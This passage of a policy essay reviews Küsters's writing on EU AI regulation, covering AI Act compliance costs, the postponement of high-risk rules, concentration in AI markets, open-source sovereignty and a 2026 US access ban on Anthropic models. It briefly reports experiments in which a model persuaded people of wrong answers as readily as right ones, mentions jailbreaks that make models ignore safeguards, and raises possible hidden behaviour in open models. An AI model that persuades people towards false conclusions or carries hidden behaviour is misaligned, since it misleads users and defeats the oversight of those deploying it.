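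Small firms worry most about the cost of a quality management system, put at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. dotmagazine (2025) repeated this as an estimate for SMEs, but it comes from the same 2021 study and applies to a firm that starts from nothing. A medical device maker that already has such a system would pay much less, and the Act lets small providers scale theirs to their size. Even so, a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a set-up cost of roughly a tenth of its revenue, and the yearly maintenance would cost more than the maximum fine. An owner might prefer to risk the fine, but authorities can also order a system off the market, which could put a company with one product out of business.

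Compliance also takes time. Technical standards translate the Act's general duties into specific procedures, and a firm that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) presents a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which found that providers need at least twelve months to implement the standards but would have had about six. The study draws on the accounts of providers, who know their work best but also have an interest in a later deadline.

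These estimates don't refute Küsters, because none of them measures the Act's benefits. But given these estimates, his optimism depends on relief that barely existed when he wrote. In the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, business groups complained that only 15 of 45 standards had been published, only eight of 27 member states had designated market surveillance authorities, and only one had a working sandbox. Start-ups can't benefit from priority access to sandboxes until the sandboxes are running.

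Some in industry want more than standards delivered on time. The German AI Association, KIBV (2026), asked lawmakers to stop larger companies from using contracts to push compliance duties onto small providers that lack the capacity and control to fulfil them. This request closely fits Küsters's view of responsibility. Meta (2026) went further and called EU regulation "a primary cause" of Europe's digital decline, citing a fall in Europe's share of the global market value of technology, media and telecom companies from 30% in 2000 to 7%. That comparison can't show much about the AI Act, which entered into force only in 2024. It also starts near the peak of the dot-com bubble, when European telecom companies were worth far more than they are now.

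### Firms outside Europe

Küsters addressed his paper to SMEs worldwide, and in a narrow sense he was right to, because the Act applies to foreign firms that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output for use there. For example, a software company in Ohio that ranks applicants for a Munich employer must comply, but it gets less help than a German competitor because only SMEs with an office or branch in the EU have priority access to the sandboxes.

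The larger claim is that firms and governments elsewhere will adopt the EU's rules voluntarily, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. The effect is strongest when keeping two versions of a product costs more than applying the strictest rules everywhere. That may be true of a large language model, which a company trains once and sells worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice, but Meta refused. The Brussels effect is less likely for a hiring tool, because a vendor can write the documentation the EU requires only for European customers.

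Governments have copied the EU only selectively. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also has special duties for "high-impact" AI, but its fines are far lower. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) expects the code to influence other countries, but acknowledges that how far they will follow EU rules on AI is "hotly debated". A small firm with no European customers therefore has little reason to prepare for the Act now. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules, so other governments will have to wait longer to see whether those rules work.

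### The Digital Fitness Check

In November 2025 the Commission began a "Digital Fitness Check", a review of how its digital laws work together. Agence Europe's *European Commission seeking views on how to further streamline its digital legislative* (2025) reported that the consultation would run until 11 March 2026. Two weeks after it closed, Küsters, Eckhardt and Vöpel (2026), in *A Comment on the EU Digital Fitness Check*, argued that counting laws or duties is a poor way to measure the burden on firms, and that ambiguous definitions and conflicting rules do more harm. They gave the example of the Commission's plan for a single portal for reporting security incidents, which would let firms send all their reports to one place but would not reduce the number they owe.

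Their paper proposes using generative AI to search the EU's laws, in all their languages, for terms whose meaning varies between laws and for duties that conflict. This seems a good use of the technology, because lawyers can check each result against the texts. Resolving the conflicts would still require political choices, for example between open interfaces and security.

Küsters and colleagues saw three gaps in the AI Act. They wanted clearer rules on who in a chain of companies is liable when an AI system causes harm, and invoked Eucken's principle that those who take decisions and reap the benefits must also bear the risks. They considered the status of autonomous agents unresolved. They also objected to the split in enforcement between the Commission and national authorities. Governments had not designated many of these authorities by the August 2025 deadline.

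Küsters and colleagues proposed an independent European Digital Enforcement Authority, modelled on the European Central Bank, to remedy inconsistent enforcement. It would start with the laws on digital markets and online platforms and might later coordinate with the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Independence would protect enforcement from trade disputes with Washington. But the central bank has one main goal, stable prices, and anyone can check whether it has met that goal. A digital authority would have to weigh competition against security and privacy. Küsters and colleagues want "explicit political guidance" for such decisions, which is hard to combine with insulation from politics.

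### The postponement

The Commission ruled out any delay to the AI Act in July 2025 but proposed one that November, in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law adopted in 2026 postpones the rules for the sensitive areas in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postpones the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

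The proposal also offered relief of the kind Küsters favours. According to the law firm CMS, a leaked draft extended the advantages for SMEs to companies with up to about 750 employees. It also allowed firms to process sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The Commission's official proposal included both measures. The data measure would ease the conflict between privacy and checks for ethnic bias.

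The case for delay rests on the missing standards. Without them, each firm has to work out for itself what "appropriate" data quality means, and a large company can afford more lawyers for this than a small one. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance called for the duties to start for SMEs at least six months after all standards, sandboxes and guidance were ready. The Commission proposed a similar mechanism, with the present dates as final deadlines. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for firms to plan around, but the same problem will return if the standards are still incomplete in late 2027.

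Critics of the delay object that job applicants and borrowers, whom the Act is meant to protect, will wait sixteen months longer for its safeguards, and in some cases much longer. If a private firm's high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, it is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could escape the duties for years. The delay also penalises firms that prepared on time, since they have paid for compliance and their rivals have not. If companies expect postponements, fewer will prepare, and their lack of preparation becomes an argument for another delay. Ordoliberals should find this troubling, because Eucken counted constancy of economic policy among the conditions of a working market, and Küsters and colleagues called for "time-consistent" rules in March 2026.

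The critics are right about these drawbacks, but enforcing duties without standards would have hurt small firms most. Lawmakers could have delayed only the more technical duties. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them, so that duty could have started in August 2026.

Boost AI (2026), a newsletter for SMEs, advised readers in July to use the delay and start with a simple map of where they use AI, what data it needs and which uses affect people's jobs or credit. This costs little and will stay useful whatever the standards require. Testing a hiring tool for bias is also worth doing now, because employers are liable for discrimination under existing law. Full technical documentation can wait until the relevant standards are close to final, since a firm that writes it now may have to rewrite it.

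## Market concentration and European digital sovereignty

The AI Act sets rules for building and using AI, but does little about the market power of the companies that supply it. In *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025), Küsters argues that this power is dangerous because it is both economic and political. The title alludes to Adam Smith's "invisible hand". Prices can guide a market only if no single company controls the signals that buyers and sellers respond to, and Küsters fears that language models will give a few companies that control.

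### One answer instead of ten links

Someone looking for a hotel in Lyon used to get a page of links from a search engine and compare them. A chatbot recommends one or two hotels and explains why they are a good choice. It finds, ranks and describes the options out of the user's sight, so whoever runs it can influence both what people look at and what they do next. In a December 2024 American survey, 27% of respondents said they used AI tools instead of search engines.

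Küsters describes three ways an AI model's answer can be biased. First, models learn from web pages that over-represent English and Western views. Second, companies add filters. In an experiment he cites, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 gave a nuanced answer about Taiwan's statehood when it ran on a laptop, but a vaguer one in DeepSeek's own app. Third, wording matters even when the facts are the same. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people more effectively than human persuaders with a cash incentive, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. In other experiments, with 2,582 participants, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' attitudes even when the researchers had warned them.

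To act against a company, a competition authority needs a "theory of harm", an account of how the company's conduct does damage. Küsters's theory begins with a feedback loop in which a popular model attracts more users, whose data improves the model. The model's owner can then shape what customers want as well as sell to them. Authorities may overlook this because they mostly examine prices and market shares, and a chatbot can be free and have only a small share of advertising revenue. The eventual harm, in Küsters's account, is that a private company sets rules for public debate without voters' approval.

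The feedback loop is the weakest part, and Küsters concedes in the same paper that models are becoming interchangeable. ICLE (2024), an American law and economics centre, told Japan's competition authority that such data effects do not shield established AI companies from competition. Language models have also weakened Google Search, an older gatekeeper. *What if disruption really happens* (Goehsl, 2026) describes growing pressure on it from services that answer questions directly. In January 2023, Küsters hoped that ChatGPT might break the power of existing platforms.

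Küsters's evidence on persuasion is better, but it shows what a model can do in an experiment, not how companies use it. His closest evidence of company practice is a leaked OpenAI presentation that offered partner publishers "priority placement", though he notes that placements in ChatGPT were not sponsored at the time. According to the OECD, AI agents may make it easier to search for products but may also steer consumers.

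Existing competition law also covers more than his theory suggests. In the 2022 Google Android case, which concerned a free product, the EU's General Court linked access to several sources of information with "plurality in a democratic society". In June 2025 the Dutch competition authority allowed the media company DPG to buy RTL Nederland on condition that it protect editorial independence and free access to news. Küsters cites both cases as models, though he doubts that competition authorities have the expertise for such judgements.

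Küsters's concern is most convincing where no company is dominant. If ten models are trained on the same web pages, they may all lean the same way, and breaking up a company won't help. Here he suggests "utility engineering", which measures a model's preferences through thousands of dilemmas and then retrains it towards a target chosen democratically by the mini-publics he and Wörsdörfer had proposed. But if every model had to meet the same target, users would have less variety than now. It would be safer to require companies to disclose their filters and paid placements, and to let users choose among models with different leanings.

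### Where the market is concentrated

In *Competition in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to a Commission consultation, Küsters and Kullas (2024) examined each part of the industry separately to find out where power lies. They revised their findings in January 2026.

| Part of the industry | March 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No immediate problem | Somewhat worse, because of exclusive deals with publishers |
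| Chips and cloud computing | The most serious bottleneck | Still the most serious bottleneck |
| Models | "Winner-takes-most", with OpenAI ahead | Several strong competitors, some of them open |
| Applications | Early risks | Worse, as chatbots turn into shops and app stores |

The biggest change was in models. Anthropic had 42% of the market for AI coding tools, twice OpenAI's share. In 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for open models. Customers don't always choose the cheapest suitable model. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, closed models accounted for 80% of use although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Küsters and Kullas suspect that brand names and the effort of switching are part of the reason.

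Competition in chips and cloud computing is much weaker. Nvidia sold 80% to 92% of AI chips, depending on how one defines the market. Its customers find it hard to switch because developers have written so much software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63% of the world's cloud market, while European providers held 15% of their home market. The dominant companies also finance AI developers that are their customers. Much of Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI came as credits that OpenAI could spend only on Microsoft's cloud.

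Küsters and Kullas mainly want authorities to work faster. In-depth EU merger investigations took more than 22 months on average in 2024, and the market can change several times in that period. They propose partly automated monthly market assessments and quicker reviews of large AI partnerships. Providers of systemic-risk models would face a yearly check of market concentration, which could trigger a wider inquiry. Küsters and Kullas also want companies to make it easier for users to compare models and switch between them. They also mention letting people take their chatbot history to a competitor.

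An obvious objection draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who described competition as a discovery process whose results no official can predict. OpenAI's lead shrank without EU intervention. Küsters and Kullas reply that new developers could enter only because they could still obtain chips, data and staff, which are becoming harder to get. This is a good reason to investigate Nvidia and the cloud companies, but not necessarily to hurry, since their dominance has lasted for years. Speed matters more when a company uses an existing product to shut out competitors, because an excluded newcomer might not survive a two-year inquiry. In December 2025, for example, the Commission began to investigate Meta for barring other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp's business service while keeping its own.

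### Two forecasts from January 2023

In his ChatGPT paper, Küsters predicted that no company would take the whole market "in the very long run". He reasoned that developers used similar data and designs, and that cloud providers used the same chips. He was more pessimistic in March 2024, when he and Kullas expected OpenAI to win in the short and medium term. The earlier forecast has held up better, and competition arrived sooner than he expected. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found fierce competition between the leading developers, but also large economies of scale that could concentrate the market later.

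He also predicted that OpenAI would remain below the Digital Markets Act's gatekeeper thresholds for a long time unless a large technology company bought it. He gave the thresholds as €6.5 billion in annual turnover and 45 million monthly users. The turnover figure comes from the Commission's 2020 proposal. The adopted Act requires €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three financial years or a market value of €75 billion in the last one. The user figure was right but applies only to users in the EU, and a gatekeeper also needs at least 10,000 business users there a year.

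Much of his forecast failed the alternative test of market value. Investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion when he wrote, but at $157 billion in October 2024. OpenAI also reported that the average number of monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function rose from 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 to 120.4 million in the six months to September.

At the end of 2025 OpenAI was still not a gatekeeper. The Commission was considering whether to treat ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which would require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to society. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper only once it has passed the user thresholds in three consecutive financial years. If 2025 was the first, the presumption could not apply to ChatGPT before 2028, though the Commission can designate a company earlier after a market investigation.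 Küsters may therefore be right for some time that OpenAI is not formally a gatekeeper, but he was wrong to think that it would stay too small to become one.

Size is no longer the main obstacle to designating AI companies as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. The Act covers listed types of service, including search engines and virtual assistants, but it doesn't mention chatbots or the models behind them. Küsters proposed in 2025 that the EU amend it so that a company could be designated a gatekeeper on the basis of its model. That would help businesses that compete with the company's other services, because gatekeepers may not rank their own services above those of competitors.

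### Open source and decentralisation

Competition law can restrain a dominant supplier, but it can't create a European alternative. Küsters and the political scientist Cecilia Sottilotta argued in January 2025 that EU digital policy involves trade-offs between fundamental rights, security and competitiveness. For example, a hospital that keeps patient data on its own servers to protect it might have to use a weaker model.

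*The Algorithmic Hand* recommends that policymakers first secure what every good outcome requires, such as the enforcement of competition law, and then add measures that are helpful but not essential. Küsters put subsidised computing power for European open-source projects among the measures that "may not be strictly necessary".

His book *Small is beautiful 2.0* (February 2026) looks for a path between American companies' pursuit of scale and Chinese state control. The title refers to the economist E. F. Schumacher, who made the case for small, local technology in the 1970s. In an interview, the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *From market failure to a question of democracy* (2026), Küsters calls for three things:

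- Open-source software should become basic infrastructure. He cites the International Criminal Court's move away from Microsoft's office software.
- Local authorities and smaller firms should get money and legal freedom to test decentralised services, such as platforms that their users own together.
- Governments should buy software that supports open standards and local control, even if it isn't the cheapest.

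Public purchasing is probably the most practical of these. A ministry that uses open software can change its supplier without converting all its documents, and its orders give young companies a first large customer. A preference for open standards fits ordoliberalism better than a preference for local suppliers, because it is a general rule that any company can satisfy. Favouring local suppliers protects some companies from competition and gives officials more discretion.

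The Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 takes a similar direction. It encourages public bodies to consider European and open-source AI, and sets aside about €1 billion to help companies and authorities adopt the technology. Küsters had mixed views on it. The preference for open source fits the aims of his book, but €1 billion spread over about ten sectors will not make the state the large, reliable customer he wants it to be.

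### The access ban of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government cited security, in particular "jailbreaks", tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. In *US Access Ban on Anthropic’s Fable/Mythos 5*, Küsters called this reasoning flimsy because every leading model is vulnerable to jailbreaks. He acknowledged an unconfirmed report that a group linked to the Chinese government had gained access to Mythos 5, which would be a better reason.

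Küsters expected a quick reversal, and it came on 30 June. According to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, Anthropic had agreed to stronger safeguards against cyber misuse and closer cooperation with the government. Küsters had also asked whether other developers would face similar restrictions. Washington did ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

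A ban that lasted less than three weeks is strong evidence for Küsters's view of dependence. European companies could previously treat the loss of an American model as a remote possibility, but now they have to plan for it as they would for a power cut. That doesn't require every company to have a European model, since one that can switch between two American suppliers is protected unless Washington blocks both.

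Küsters fears that companies will turn to open Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek instead. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so a company can download it and keep using it whatever a government later decides. He objects that outsiders can't see how these models were trained, and that they may contain censorship or hidden behaviour. He wants Europe to build alternatives such as OpenEuroLLM, a project for open European language models.

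The Chinese models are nevertheless a strong alternative, because they are free to download and perform nearly as well as Western ones. In Küsters's own example, the model answered more openly about Taiwan on a laptop than in DeepSeek's app, which weakens the objection about censorship. Running it locally removes the app's filters, but not any bias or hidden behaviour from training. For the Leipzig start-up, a well-tested Chinese model on its own server may be a reasonable backup for ranking CVs. Hidden behaviour is a greater risk for a defence ministry, which therefore has more reason to pay for a European model. Europe also can't count on Chinese developers to keep publishing their best models.

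By this point Küsters was more insistent on European models than he had been a year earlier. He now said Europe's "only robust response" to dependence was to have "competitive AI capabilities" of its own, whereas in July 2025 he had listed subsidised computing power for European models among the things that might be unnecessary. The ban may well justify the change, but it makes cost harder to ignore.

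### Large data centres and small models

Europe has little of the computing power that the most advanced models need. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special compute zones FAQ* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the EU hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States almost 75%. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2033, according to a study by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. But if Europe tripled its AI computing power while the world total quadrupled, its share would fall below 4%. For this reason, testimony published by RAND recommends that the EU set its targets as a share of global capacity.

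cep's answer is a division of labour between Finland and Germany. cep's *Publications Archive* summarises the 2026 paper *Europe's Compute Gap and the Data Centre Backlash*, which recommends training large models in the Nordic countries because electricity there is cheap and low in emissions, the climate is cool and data centres can connect to the grid quickly. German industry would supply the demand. Companies would pool their orders in contracts lasting several years, so that investors could count on the income. cep also wants binding deadlines for planning permission and grid connections.

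The proposal makes economic sense because sending data from Helsinki to Stuttgart costs much less than sending a comparable amount of electricity. CSC, Finland's national computing centre for science, likewise argues that concentrating data centres in suitable regions can make Europe's data economy cheaper and greener. The proposal is harder to reconcile with *Small is beautiful 2.0*. In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Küsters wanted Europe to invest in "diverse data centres" that run small, specialised models, whereas the Finnish sites would be large and train large models. In another 2026 comment, cep warned against relying on "multi-billion-euro mega-projects", though that comment was about the Arctic and praised Finnish icebreakers as a capability that other countries would struggle to replace.

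Small models are enough for many tasks. A machine builder that wants to detect faulty parts needs good factory data more than it needs a general-purpose model. Küsters is right that a small model trained for one task can beat a large general one at that task, and it costs much less to run. Decentralisation works well for such tasks because each firm can adapt a model to its own needs and keep its data.

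With the most advanced models, however, most of the cost arises before the first customer uses them, so a developer with ten times as many customers can spread it much more thinly. Splitting the work among many small European developers would waste money and chips. DeepSeek is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because the $5.6 million figure for training its V3 model covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments or the purchase of the chips.

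cep has also proposed two tracks for Germany: AI for industry, and advanced models of the country's own. German manufacturers have specialised data and engineering knowledge that American developers lack, so the industrial track builds on an existing strength. Purely national models would face the problem of scale in its most severe form, because Germany would bear the whole cost for a fraction of Europe's customers. A shared European effort would make more sense.

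The book and the call for large facilities are therefore compatible, but only if decentralisation refers to ownership and access rather than building size. A large data centre can serve hundreds of independent developers, but the pooled contracts would have to reserve capacity for smaller firms, or the biggest industrial customers would book most of it. Ownership matters just as much. If an American cloud company ran the Finnish site, Washington might still be able to restrict access to it, and even a European owner would probably have to buy its chips from Nvidia. cep describes ownership as one of the main unresolved questions about data centres. Europe should settle it before signing multi-year contracts.
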